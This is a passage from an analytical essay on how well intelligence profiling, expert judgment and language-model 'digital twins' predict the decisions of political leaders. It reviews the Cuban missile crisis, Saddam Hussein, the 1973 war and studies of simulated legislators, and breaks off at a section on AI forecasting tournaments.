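Several of the best-known failures have the same cause, which Sherman Kent identified in the case of Cuba. Kent headed the CIA office that drafted national intelligence estimates, including one issued on 19 September 1962 about the Soviet arms buildup on the island. The analysts had considered whether Khrushchev might install nuclear missiles there and judged that this would be incompatible with Soviet practice to date. The first missiles had already arrived, and an American spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October.

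Kent (1964), in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, denies that his staff ignored evidence of the missiles, because there was hardly any. Observers in Cuba had supplied more than a thousand pieces of information in six months. The CIA's inspector general later picked out eight that might have referred to the missiles, and Kent thought that only two or three of these should have given a reader pause. None of those had arrived by 19 September. The analysts therefore reasoned from precedent that Soviet leaders, who had been careful in earlier crises and must have known how Americans felt about Cuba, would not take such a risk there.

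"We could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake," Kent wrote. He also claimed some vindication because Khrushchev had to withdraw the missiles, which showed that the analysts had been right about how the United States would react and Khrushchev had been wrong. This is true, but it would not have helped anyone who had relied on the estimate.

Kent thought that an analyst can usually predict a foreign leader who is sane, has to discuss the decision with others, understands his country's interests and is well informed. He said estimates built on these assumptions had been right in hundreds of cases. But they fail when a leader makes a dramatically bad decision, and these are often the decisions other governments most need to foresee. John McCone, the director of the CIA, did suspect missiles in Cuba, but he based this on Soviet equipment rather than Khrushchev's personality. He reasoned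 that the Soviets were unlikely to install so many anti-aircraft missiles unless they had something to hide from spy planes.

Kent was exasperated when critics said his staff should have put themselves in Khrushchev's place, because they always tried to. He also told a story about an intelligence service that set up a mock Kremlin, staffed by its own officers and some former communists. The group produced impeccable Marxist solutions to Soviet problems, to which Stalin or Khrushchev "would not have given the time of day". An analyst who questions a chatbot version of a leader runs the same risk of getting an answer that fits that type of leader in general but not the particular person.

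Eleven years later, Israeli military intelligence misjudged Sadat in much the same way. Its analysts held that Egypt would not start a war until it had enough air power to strike Israel's main airfields, and that Syria would not attack on a large scale without Egypt. The Agranat Commission (1974), which investigated the failure, blamed a stubborn attachment to this "conception" after it had become obsolete. Sadat had decided in the autumn of 1972 to fight without the aircraft. He planned to cross the Suez Canal, hold a strip of the far bank under cover of anti-aircraft missiles, and force the great powers to take an interest.

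American analysts were wrong too. On 4 October 1973, two days before the attack, they still considered a major war unlikely, and in a document published on the day of the attack they wrote that a military initiative made little sense for Egypt. A historian's account in the CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013) partly attributes this error to a "rational actor" fallacy. Analysts doubted Sadat would start a war he expected to lose. But a military defeat could still bring him a political victory, and within two weeks the CIA was reporting that the war had made him more popular than he had ever been.

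The same agencies had understood Sadat better that May. They warned in a national estimate that if diplomacy disappointed him again, he might find it irresistible to use force to make the Americans act. They added that he could trap himself with his own threats, and that if he attacked, he would do so despite the military consequences. But they gave no date, and Sadat had threatened war so often in the previous two years without following through that when his army massed in October, analysts took it for another exercise or another bluff.

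Kipnis (2023) disputes the usual story that the war surprised Israel's leaders. He argues that they had decided long before, for political reasons, that Israel would neither strike first nor mobilise its reserves as the Arab deployments would normally have required. If he is right, we can learn less about reading Sadat from the Israeli half of the case than people suppose. His argument explains the American analysts' mistake less well, because no Israeli political decision obliged them to write that war was unlikely, although they did tend to assume that Israel would know if an attack was coming.

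Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 looks like the opposite case, because the American and British governments publicly predicted it. In early December 2021, American officials said Russia was planning an offensive early in 2022 with as many as 175,000 troops. On 22 January the British government accused Moscow of planning to install a friendly leader in Kyiv and named a candidate. On 18 February, six days before the invasion, President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to attack.

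These warnings rested mainly on evidence about Russia's troops and invasion plans, which left little need for a theory of Putin's psychology. Commercial satellites photographed the build-up, and American officials later described secret intelligence, including intercepted communications, about what the troops were for. Officials' understanding of Putin may still have affected how they interpreted this evidence. William Burns, the CIA director, had dealt with Putin for years and came back from a visit to Moscow in November 2021 more worried than before.

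The people who expected Putin not to invade Ukraine could also see the troops. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv on the day of the invasion and had to leave by road. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* afterwards that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost and that Russia had other options. The French were right about the cost, but like Kent's staff, they concluded that the leader would not make the decision because it would be a mistake.

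American officials expected Kyiv to fall within days. An intercepted plan shows what a leader intends, but it also includes any mistakes in his thinking.

There is no sign that a personality profile produced the right forecast in any of the three crises. A good profile might still have helped in all of them by showing how much risk the leader would accept and what he would count as winning.

### Saddam Hussein and Jean-Bertrand Aristide

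Saddam is a better test of profiling because Post publicly forecast his behavior before two wars. Post had no such forecast on record before Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. In the weeks before the invasion, Arab leaders assured Washington that Saddam was only making threats. Charles Allen, whose job at the CIA was to warn of war, put the chance of an attack at 60 percent in late July, largely because forces were gathering at the border.

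In December 1990, when the United Nations had given Iraq until 15 January to leave Kuwait, Post testified to Congress. In *Explaining Saddam*, Post (1990) rejected the popular idea that Saddam was a madman and described him as a judicious calculator who put survival first and had reversed course before when aggression failed. Post expected Saddam to withdraw only if he could keep his power and dignity and believed that staying endangered them. He warned that Saddam might use every weapon he had if the coalition cornered him.

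This testimony seems compatible with almost any outcome. If Saddam had withdrawn, a defender of the profile could have called him a survivor who saw the threat in time. Since he stayed and lost, a defender can say that the threat did not convince him or that the terms were too humiliating. Post gave no probability for either course. One of his more specific statements was that Saddam would keep exploiting the foreign hostages he held, but Saddam released them that same month. Whether Post was wrong even about this is arguable, because he had also expected Saddam to keep trying to divide the coalition, and releasing hostages is one way to try.

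Post was right about one important thing. The Soviet envoy Yevgeny Primakov and others thought Saddam might prefer a martyr's death to yielding, and Post said they were certainly wrong. Saddam accepted a ceasefire in 1991 and stayed in power for another twelve years. When American soldiers found him in a hole in the ground in December 2003, he had a pistol but had not fired it.

By November 2002, with a second war approaching, Post was making firmer predictions. Mail & Guardian's *'Saddam, tell me about your mum'* (2002) reports his view that Saddam would never give up his chemical and biological weapons or his nuclear programme, because they were essential to his self-image as a world-class leader. Post also predicted that Saddam, if faced with extinction, would probably set fire to the oilfields and order chemical and biological attacks on the invading troops and on Israel. He traced all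 this to a "wounded self" that began with the despair of Saddam's mother during her pregnancy.

During the invasion, Iraqi forces set fire to a handful of oil wells, compared with hundreds in 1991, and used no chemical or biological weapons. In January 2004, investigators were still looking for such weapons. David Kay, their principal adviser, admitted that everyone had expected them to be easier to find, according to Brookings (2016).

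Psychoanalysis can't fairly be blamed for this, because the CIA expected the same things on other grounds. Time summarizes the agency's own review as finding that analysts believed Saddam was still lying about his weapons because he had lied about them before. The review, which PJ Media's *We Didn't Know Nothing* (2012) quotes, found that most of what Iraq said was accurate by the end of 1995, and that analysts had not spent enough time considering whether Iraq had changed. In effect, they assumed that a leader will do what he did last time, which is usually a good baseline but failed badly here. The profile made matters worse by supplying a deeper reason why Saddam could not change.

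Post may even have been right about the motive. Saddam did want to look formidable, especially to Iran, and leaving others unsure whether he had the weapons served that purpose almost as well as having them. The same need for stature could have led him to keep the weapons or to bluff about them, so knowing about it could not show which he was doing.

Saddam also misread Washington. The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam* describes how he sent offers of better relations through back channels and could not believe that the Americans would remove him. He misjudged them partly because he thought the CIA was much better at spying than it was.

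The same *Mail & Guardian* article contains a clearer test. Post had predicted that Osama bin Laden was dead, reasoning that such a narcissistic man would not tolerate being out of the public eye for long. Then a new recording of him appeared. Bin Laden lived until 2011 and kept very quiet for much of that time.

The CIA seems to have got facts wrong about Jean-Bertrand Aristide, the elected president of Haiti whom the army had overthrown in 1991, before it came to any forecast. The New York Review of Books describes how, on 20 October 1993, the CIA's Brian Latell presented a psychological profile of Aristide to senators in a secret session at the Capitol, while Aristide was three floors below asking other senators to support his return. Leaks soon revealed that the profile portrayed him as mentally unstable and mentioned treatment at a hospital in Montreal. When reporters checked, the hospital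 had no record of him.

Haiti's military rulers had been spreading stories of the same type. Kurlansky (1994) recounts their claim to have found medication for schizophrenia, paranoia and "necrophilia" by Aristide's bed. These stories may or may not have reached the profile, but they show how easily a leader's enemies can supply material to people assessing him from a distance. American troops restored Aristide to office in October 1994, and he handed over to an elected successor on schedule in February 1996. His second presidency ended in a revolt in 2004. A warning so vague that a defender of the profile could cite that revolt as confirmation, ten years later, was not of much use to a senator deciding how to vote in 1993.

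### Forecasts about American presidents

Profilers of American politicians have less excuse for using bad evidence, since their subjects speak in public every day. The most admired forecast of an American politician is by the political scientist James David Barber, who sorted presidents by whether they were active or passive in the job and whether they seemed to enjoy it. John Dean, who was Richard Nixon's White House counsel, credits Barber in *Predicting Presidential Performance* (2004) with foreseeing that Nixon, an "active/negative" president, would destroy himself in his second term.

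Barber's other examples of the type were Woodrow Wilson, Herbert Hoover and Lyndon Johnson. All three presidencies had ended before he published the scheme in 1972, so only Nixon's downfall tested it. The scheme is also hard to apply. Dean placed George W. Bush in the active/negative group, while John DiIulio, a political scientist who had worked for Bush, thought he was active/positive, the type of Franklin Roosevelt. A forecast based on the scheme can therefore depend on who classifies the president.

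In August 2000, Aubrey Immelman, a Minnesota psychologist who scores candidates from biographies and press reports, predicted that George W. Bush would beat Al Gore by at least ten points (Unit for the Study of Personality in Politics, *Presidential Scholar Predicts Election Outcome*, 2000). He compared the extroverted Bush with Ronald Reagan and the introverted Gore with Michael Dukakis and Walter Mondale, and noted that nobody with Gore's personality profile had won since the arrival of television. He rejected the general view that the race would be close and doubted that Gore would get the usual rise in the polls after his party's convention.

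Four days later, Immelman added a note with a "judicious prediction," based on poll averages, that Bush would lead by 44 to 41 percent in early September. Gore won the popular vote by about half a percentage point, but Bush won the presidency after a dispute over Florida.

That December Immelman took the unusual and creditable step of reviewing his own record in a newspaper column. But Immelman (2000), in *Theories on personality pan out*, did not mention the double-digit victory. He counted his descriptions of the candidates' traits as borne out, for example because Gore came across as aloof and Bush chose a running mate he already trusted. He praised Bush for erasing Gore's post-convention bounce, which Immelman had doubted would occur. He attributed Gore's lead in the popular vote to the strong economy, which he said had cancelled out Bush's advantage in personality.

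The economy was just as strong in August, when Immelman made the forecast. Several academic models that relied heavily on the economy also missed badly, predicting a comfortable win for Gore. Immelman, by contrast, had been saying since March 1999 that Gore would lose to Bush. But a guess at the winner of a two-person race is right half the time, and the part of his forecast that conflicted with conventional opinion was wrong.

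Simple rules about a leader can fail in the same way as personality theories. In spring 2025 Robert Armstrong, a *Financial Times* columnist, coined the phrase "Trump always chickens out" for Donald Trump's pattern of announcing large tariffs and retreating when markets fell. For example, Trump announced sweeping tariffs on 2 April and paused most of them a week later. One strength of the rule was that events could contradict it. On 19 June Trump gave himself up to two weeks to decide whether to attack Iran's nuclear sites. Anyone who extended the rule from trade to war would have expected him to back off, but American bombers struck the sites two days later.

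### Why remembered cases mislead

All these cases are famous, so they are a poor guide to how often such forecasts come true. Profilers and agencies retell their successes, official inquiries follow disasters, and hardly anyone remembers a correct forecast that nothing would happen.

In the spring of 1973, Egypt seemed to be preparing for war, and the head of Israeli military intelligence told ministers that an attack in May was very unlikely. He was right, but in October he used much the same reasoning and was catastrophically wrong. Historians have written far more about the October forecast than about the earlier one. A fair score for his method would include both, along with every other month in which he expected no attack and none came.

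Many of the relevant files are also closed. According to the *Mail & Guardian* article, the CIA had refused to let Post see much of his own work there because it was still so secret. Outsiders therefore cannot count how many of his unit's expectations proved wrong without public notice.

Post's account of the Camp David profiles contains a joking footnote about leaders who fell from power, died or narrowly escaped assassination around the time his unit was studying them. One was President Barrientos of Bolivia. The unit had concluded that his need to prove himself as a man would probably make him burn out before his time, and shortly afterwards he died when his helicopter hit a power line. This could count as a successful forecast, since a man with something to prove may fly recklessly, but it could also be a coincidence. Post did not list the leaders who stayed healthy and in office after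 he profiled them, and there must have been many more of those.

### What happens when somebody keeps score

The remedy is to collect forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes and then count all of them. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, did this for about two decades with 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. They gave more than 80,000 probability estimates, mostly by dividing 100 percent among three possible futures, such as more of something, less of it or no change. Tetlock published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

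The experts in Tetlock's study were only slightly more accurate than someone who gave each of three possible outcomes an equal chance, and less accurate than simple statistical rules that extended recent trends. Specialists did no better in their own field than well-read outsiders. About 15 percent of the events that the experts called impossible happened. Experts who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves did better than those who explained everything with one big idea. This is a reason to doubt forecasts that trace a dictator's decisions to a single cause, such as his relationship with his mother.

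Tetlock also recorded how experts explained their wrong forecasts. They said that they had almost been right, that they were only early, that an outside event had interfered, or that they had made the right mistake. Immelman's appeal to the economy and Kent's remark about Khrushchev are explanations of the same kind.

Tetlock's next project showed that people can do considerably better. From 2011 to 2015, the research arm of American intelligence ran a tournament in which teams forecast several hundred world events. Some questions concerned named leaders, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria on a given date. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers, trained some of them in probability and grouped the best 2 percent into teams of "superforecasters". It then combined everyone's answers with a formula that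 gave more weight to people with good records. The project beat the official control group by about 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second.

The superforecasters were mostly amateurs without access to secrets or clinical profiles. They typically began with a base rate, such as how often rulers in civil wars lose power within six months, then adjusted it for the particular case and revised it often. This works well for predicting whether Assad would stay in power, because the great majority of rulers in office today will still be there in six months. It would have helped less in predicting whether he would order a particular attack.

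Professional analysts can also be accurate. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit that Barnes had directed and that covered the Middle East and Africa. About 94 percent rated the actual outcome as more likely than not. The forecasts as a whole explained roughly three-quarters of the variation in outcomes, whereas always forecasting the base rate would have explained none. If anything, the analysts were too cautious, since events they called likely happened even more often than they predicted. They were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more for policy.

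These results are so much better than those of Tetlock's experts that the questions must have differed. Intelligence analysts choose much of what they forecast, and a memorandum may contain several safe statements for every bold one. Tetlock's experts answered questions he had designed to be difficult, often about events years away. Mandel and Barnes found lower accuracy on the harder forecasts. They didn't test the analysts against a rule such as always predicting no change, which might have done well on the easier forecasts.

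None of the three projects measured how much a psychological profile contributes to a forecast's accuracy. To find out, a researcher could give a leader's profile to a random half of the forecasters in a tournament, give the other half an equally long briefing on the leader's political situation, and compare the two groups' Brier scores over a few hundred decisions. No such experiment seems to have been published, although it would cost very little by the standards of intelligence agencies.

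### The arithmetic of rare decisions

Suppose an experiment showed that profiles give better warning of an attack than a drop in integrative complexity does. Assume again that 2 percent of 1,000 international crises end in an attack. An analyst using the profile correctly flags 80 percent of the leaders who will attack and wrongly flags 10 percent of those who won't. That false alarm rate is half the one assumed for the complexity measure.

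| | Attack follows | No attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alarm | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 alarms, or about 14 percent, would be right, and that probably assumes a much better tool than anyone has. For half the alarms to be right, the analyst could wrongly flag only 16 of the 980 peaceful leaders, or 1.6 percent.

Counting correct answers is a bad way to judge warnings. A person who always answered "no attack" would be right in 98 percent of the crises but would miss all 20 attacks, while the analyst with the profile would be right in about 90 percent and catch 16 of the attacks. The value of a warning depends on the risk of acting on it. An alarm that is right one time in seven easily justifies putting air defences on alert. But if a government struck first whenever the alarm sounded, about six of every seven wars it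 started would be against leaders who would not have attacked.

The same profile becomes much more useful once other evidence has raised the base rate. Analysts can see this by working in odds:

Odds of attack after an alarm = odds before × (0.80 / 0.10)

With a base rate of 2 percent, the odds before the alarm are 2 to 98. Multiplying by 8 gives 16 to 98, or 14 percent, as in the table. If satellites show an army assembling at the border with field hospitals and fuel, and one in three such build-ups ends in an attack, the odds before the alarm are 1 to 2. The alarm raises them to 4 to 1, an 80 percent chance of an attack.

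This assumes that the profile distinguishes among leaders who have massed their troops as well as it does among leaders in general. That is optimistic, because a leader who is bluffing will try to look like one who intends to attack. But it suggests that a profiler would have been most useful to the French in February 2022, when the troops were already in place and the disagreement was about Putin himself.

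## Whether language models can predict individual politicians

In February 2022, an analyst who doubted that Putin would invade Ukraine could read a profile of him but not question it. CIA analysts can now question a chatbot that imitates a foreign leader. A model trained on a leader's public words might show how the leader would respond to a situation that no profiler had considered. Researchers have tested the idea on legislators and ordinary people, and so far the models reflect the positions of a politician's party much better than the politician's individual views.

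### Simulated leaders already in use

The New York Times reported in January 2025 that the CIA had spent about two years developing a chatbot that simulates leaders, to help with the profiles analysts use to predict leaders' behaviour. Nand Mulchandani, then the agency's chief technology officer, praised it as an app that the agency had deployed in a "cheaper, faster fashion". His comment suggests that the software project went well, but he gave no figure for how often a simulated leader's answers matched what the real leader went on to do. Outsiders cannot calculate that figure without knowing which leaders the agency has simulated and what analysts have asked them.

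The CIA has since announced more tools that are broadly similar. In April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said it would build AI "co-workers" into all its analytic platforms within a couple of years. According to *CIA To Integrate AI 'Co-Workers' To Process Intelligence, Catch Spies* (Lindrea, 2026), the co-workers' uses will include anticipating adversaries' hostile moves.

Private companies offer simulations too. The Defense Post's *Anadyr Horizon Simulates How Decisions Trigger Geopolitical Crises With Red Horizon* describes software from Anadyr Horizon, a New York firm, that models how decisions by governments, armies and markets could escalate into a crisis. The firm's chief executive, Arvid Bell, used to lecture at Harvard, and one of its advisers, William Usher, spent 32 years at the CIA, according to The Cipher Brief's *Dr. Arvid Bell*.

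In The Cipher Brief in 2026, Bell and Usher acknowledged their surprise when the United States and Iran announced a ceasefire. They had simulated the confrontation between the two countries, covering hundreds of possible paths and including "cognitive profiles" of the main actors. Back channels and arrangements to avoid clashes at sea appeared often in the simulations, while formal settlements and lasting ceasefires were rare.

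Bell and Usher offer three explanations. The negotiators may have made private concessions, the leaders' priorities may have shifted, or the agreement may manage the conflict without settling it. The simulations did rather well if the third explanation is right, since they had produced many arrangements of that type. But if the leaders' priorities shifted, the simulations did badly, because a simulated leader is supposed to show when the real one's priorities will change.

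One surprise can't refute a forecast that an event is unlikely, but the article doesn't give the probability that the simulations assigned to the ceasefire. A 20 percent forecast would have a Brier score of 0.64, and a 5 percent forecast would have a score of 0.90. Without that probability and the firm's other forecasts, nobody can tell whether its simulated leaders predict better than a base rate.

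### How a digital twin works

A digital twin is a language model that receives one person's data and answers or acts as that person. In *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress*, Helm, Chen and colleagues (2025) built twins of members of Congress from a database of more than 3 million of their posts and reposts on Twitter, now X. Their method has four steps, and simpler twins leave some of them out.

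1. Persona prompt. The researcher tells the model whom to imitate, in this case with the words "You are U.S. congressperson" and a name.
2. Retrieval. A search program finds something the person has written on the subject and adds it to the prompt. The program represents each post as a list of 768 numbers, so that posts with similar meanings have similar numbers, and picks the post closest to the question.
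3. Generation. The model writes what the person might say. Its wording varies from one attempt to the next, so the researchers ask the same question 20 times and average the results.
4. Classification. A second program turns the generated text into a prediction, such as a vote for or against a bill.

In the last step, ChatGPT wrote 20 questions for each bill, such as whether the member supported the relief measures in it, and every twin answered all of them. Each member's averaged answers form a table of 20 rows and 768 columns. The distance between two members is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their tables, so members whose twins gave similar answers are close together. To predict a member's vote, the program looks at the nearest members whose votes it already has. If it uses five neighbours and four of them voted for the bill, it predicts a vote in favour.

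The method therefore requires data on how most members voted on the bill in question. Helm and colleagues gave the program the votes of nine tenths of the members, had it predict the votes of the remaining tenth, and repeated this until it had predicted everyone's. This is a reasonable way to test whether the twins' answers contain information about votes, but it is much easier than forecasting a vote before anyone has cast one.

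### Members of Congress

Helm and colleagues used Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta released in April 2024. It was good at imitating how members write. For each of 100 members, the researchers had a program try to tell the twin's posts from the real member's. For 16 of them, this was at least as hard as telling apart two batches of a real member's posts.

The results for votes also looked good at first, with a median accuracy of 0.87 over 13 bills. When the program used only the real posts that the search had found, instead of the twins' answers, the median was 0.62. Helm and colleagues conclude that the model can turn posts that contain little about a vote into text that reveals more.

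But the persona prompt includes the member's name, so a model that has learned the member's party could write a typical Republican or Democratic answer without using the posts. The researchers could have checked this by repeating the vote test with the names but not the posts. They made that comparison only for the imitation of writing style.

The more important comparison is with the party-line rule, which predicts that each member will vote as most of the party does. The twins sometimes did worse than this rule, as with the American Rescue Plan Act of 2021, President Biden's pandemic relief bill, which almost every House Democrat and no House Republican supported. Helm and colleagues suggest that some Republicans may have voted against their own policy preferences because the bill was going to pass anyway and opposing it showed loyalty. If so, the twins may have accurately reflected those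 members' views of the bill even though they predicted the votes incorrectly.

The twins did beat the party-line rule on bills where many members broke with their party. These are the votes that a lobbyist would want to predict, and Helm and colleagues designed a "flip score" for them. It uses the fact that the House often votes before the Senate:

Flip score = 1 / distance from the senator to the nearest House member of the same party who broke with the party

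A Republican senator gets a high score if their twin answers much like the twin of a House Republican who rebelled. If nobody in the senator's party rebelled, the score is zero. Across four bills, senators with higher scores were more likely to break with their party. The R² was above 0.8, but the researchers calculated it from the averages of six groups of senators. Averaging hides most of the variation between individuals, so the score is probably much less reliable for any single senator.

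Helm and colleagues propose that activists and lobbyists use the score to decide which senators to contact. This could help a little with steering by saving effort otherwise spent on senators who will never change their vote, but the score is no guide to what to say to a senator. A senator with a high score may also have already decided to rebel, in which case a lobbyist who calls the day before the vote could mistakenly believe that the call changed it.

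Helm, Chen and colleagues have become a little more cautious about their model. In 2025 they wrote that it reasonably satisfied the definition of a digital twin. In the version of *Toward A Digital Twin of U.S. Congress* published in July 2026, they wrote that it "moves towards" satisfying the definition.

### Members of the European Parliament

Votes in the European Parliament are harder to predict because most members belong to both a national party and a European group, which can disagree. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) tested language models on 27,770 votes that 710 members cast on 47 major proposals in 2024. It used two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, both from 2024.

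The European twins were simpler than the American ones. The prompt gave the member's name, age, gender, birthplace, country, national party and European group. It included the speeches that the groups' representatives had made about the proposal, with names and parties removed. The model had to answer "for", "against" or "abstention". Unlike the congressional program, it received no other members' votes on the same proposal, so its task was closer to a real forecast.

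The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached a weighted F1 score of 0.793. F1 combines precision and recall. For votes against a proposal, for example, precision is the share of the model's "against" predictions that were correct, and recall is the share of actual "against" votes that the model predicted.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The weighted score is the average of the F1 scores for the three kinds of vote, weighted by how common each kind is. About 77 percent of the votes were in favour, 17 percent against and 6 percent abstentions. A program that always answered "for" would have a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 1 on votes in favour, which gives an F1 of 0.87. Its F1 on the other two kinds would be zero. Its weighted score would therefore be 0.77 × 0.87, or about 0.67, and Kreutner and colleagues report 0.666 from the exact figures. That program would be right 77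 percent of the time, so a score of 0.793 does not mean that 79 percent of predictions were correct.

The model clearly beat this baseline, but the baseline is weak because it ignores party. To see which information mattered, the researchers varied how much they gave a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B.

| What the prompt contained | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| Name only | 0.681 |
| Name and European group | 0.718 |
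| Name and national party | 0.722 |
| All the personal details | 0.728 |

Adding the national party to the name raised the score by 0.041, and adding the remaining details raised it by another 0.006. When the researchers replaced the list of details with a fuller biography, summarized from the member's Wikipedia article, the best model's score fell slightly, from 0.793 to 0.779, but some of the smaller models improved.

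The models started with little information about the individual politicians. When the 8B model was given only a name, its answers included the right European group at least once for just 150 of the 653 members who belonged to one. It would have far more information about a prime minister, although much of that would be about reputation.

The models failed most clearly on abstentions. The best model almost never predicted one, and the Qwen models predicted more of them, usually wrongly. This had only a limited effect on the score, since a program that got every other vote right and labelled every abstention "for" would still score about 0.91. But abstentions are some of the most interesting votes, because a member may abstain when the national party wants one thing and the European group another. Kreutner and colleagues point out that a real politician's career depends on handling such conflicts,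 whereas a model faces no consequences for voting the wrong way.

The model predicted about as much disagreement within parties as there really was, but a forecaster can get the number of rebels right and still name the wrong ones. For the centre-left and liberal groups, the model usually got the group's position right, and most of its mistakes were about members who voted against their group, so it tended to fail when knowing the group's position wasn't enough.

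### Twins of ordinary people

Perhaps these twins failed to capture individuals because they had too little information about them. Peng, Gui and colleagues tested twins that had much more in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). Their volunteers had spent almost two and a half hours answering over 500 questions about their personality, finances, politics and reasoning. The researchers put all of a person's answers into the prompt of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. They then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes and compared each person's answers with the twin's.

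They measured accuracy by how far apart the two answers were:

Accuracy = 1 − (average gap between twin and person / range of the scale)

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and their twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Correlation instead measures whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also gave higher answers.

| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation |
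|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts, including party | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only modestly better than the 0.629 that random answers get. The hundreds of extra questions barely improved on the accuracy the model achieved with 14 demographic facts, and the difference was not statistically significant. They did improve the correlation, but only to 0.197, which means that the twins' answers account for about 4 percent of the variation between people. By the rough calculation used earlier for presidents' power imagery, a twin would correctly place a person above or below average about 56 percent of the time.

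Earlier studies had been much more encouraging. One reported that twins built from two-hour interviews predicted people's answers to a standard survey 85 percent as accurately as those people repeated their own answers two weeks later. Its correlations were also much higher, but it calculated them across questions for each person, and a twin can do well on that measure by giving popular answers. Peng and colleagues calculated theirs across people for each question, which tests whether a twin captures how a person differs from others, as it must to predict a particular leader.

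Peng and colleagues found five ways in which the twins distorted the people they imitated:

- They were too alike. For 94 percent of the outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than the people's did, and a full twin's answers were closer to those of the model without any personal information than to the person's own.
- They relied on stereotypes, and stayed close to what the model would have answered from demographics alone.
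- They represented some groups better than others. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.
- They had a political slant. They trusted people more, were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare, and were more relaxed about employers using algorithms to hire.
- They were too rational and too well informed. On questions with a correct answer, they tended to give it even when the person had not.

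Leaders are mostly educated and rich, which should make their digital twins more accurate, but many of the leaders intelligence agencies most want to understand are not moderate, which should make their twins less accurate. The correlations were also lower for political questions and for questions where one answer looks better than the other.

Excessive rationality could be the most serious of these faults in a crisis. A twin that leans towards the sensible answer would tend to repeat the error Kent's analysts made about Khrushchev.

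Peng and colleagues found little sign that newer models do better. They also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, but the highest correlation from any version was 0.232, which came from GPT-4.1 with its random variation turned off. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the test is worth repeating. However, a more capable model could make some of the distortions worse, because it would be even more likely to give the correct answer to a question the person got wrong.

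### Why a head of government is harder to simulate

The model's own preferences interfere with its imitation of a politician. When Kreutner and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the speeches but no politician to imitate, it supported 43 of the 47 proposals. They then had a model rewrite the speeches to argue the opposite side, and support fell to 32. When the prompt included a persona, the rewritten speeches hardly affected the votes of simulated centrists, but changed those of simulated far-left and far-right members much more often.

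The researchers think the model has difficulty maintaining a position far from its own, though they note differences in the style of the speeches may have contributed. If they are right, a simulated social democrat will be fairly stable, while a simulated autocrat may give way to whoever has just argued with him. An analyst could then get the impression that the real autocrat is open to persuasion.

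The language used to question a model may also affect its answers. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) cites research that found models describe international tensions differently in different languages. An analyst who questions a simulated foreign president in English might therefore get different answers from a colleague who uses the president's own language, and neither would know which answers were more accurate.

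A second difficulty is that the model may already have learned the outcome it is supposed to predict. Testing a simulated Khrushchev on the Cuban missile crisis would be pointless, because every large model's training data describes what he did. Peng and colleagues saw a small version of this with the default effect, people's tendency to accept whatever option is already selected. Their twins showed the effect strongly in a classic experiment that many textbooks describe, but not in a newly designed one.

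The studies of legislators only partly dealt with this problem. Kreutner and colleagues chose Llama because its stated training cut-off came before the first vote in their data, but the makers of Qwen2.5 have not disclosed its cut-off. Earlier votes on similar proposals could also have helped either model. In the American study, Congress had passed the relief bill three years before Meta released Llama 3, so the model may have learned how members voted. Helm and colleagues say that most of their other bills were voted on in or after the month Llama 3 was released. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), which examines how models reason about a crisis as it unfolds, treats such leakage as a persistent problem in tests of geopolitical forecasting.

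A third difficulty is that heads of government rarely make the same kind of decision twice. A legislator casts hundreds of recorded votes, so a researcher can soon tell whether a twin beats the party line. Suppose a twin of a president predicts 70 percent of his major decisions correctly and a simple rule predicts 60 percent. Over ten decisions, the simple rule would get seven or more right 38 percent of the time. A researcher would need about 180 decisions to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the twin was better.

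A president makes 180 decisions if vetoes, appointments and pardons count, but a twin that predicts his vetoes may be useless for predicting whether he will go to war. Testing twins of many leaders together would provide enough important decisions to show whether the method works on average, but not whether an analyst should trust the twin of a particular leader who is moving troops.

A simulated leader may also repeat the real leader's lies about what he will do. Before February 2022, the Russian government repeatedly denied that it planned to invade Ukraine, and a twin that had learned to talk like Putin would have issued the same denials. Members of Congress are easier to predict in this respect because they usually want voters to know where they stand. Peng's volunteers also had little reason to lie, and they answered hundreds of private questions that no foreign leader would answer for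 the CIA.

### AI in forecasting tournaments

An analyst can avoid the denials by asking a model questions about the leader instead of asking it to play the leader. AI systems in forecasting tournaments work this way, giving probabilities for events that have not happened yet. Leakage is much less of a problem there because no model's training data contains the answers.

An AI forecasting system is usually an ordinary language model plus a program that leads it through the research (Alexander 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs simple ones of its own for comparison. They search the news, then follow a prompt to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the event might or might not come about. The prompt also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. Each system makes five forecasts, which the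 program combines into one.

Metaculus compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters who have excellent records on the platform. For a question whose answer turns out to be yes, the score is

Score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. The last column below shows what each average score would amount to on a single question, if the professionals had said 80 percent and the event had happened.

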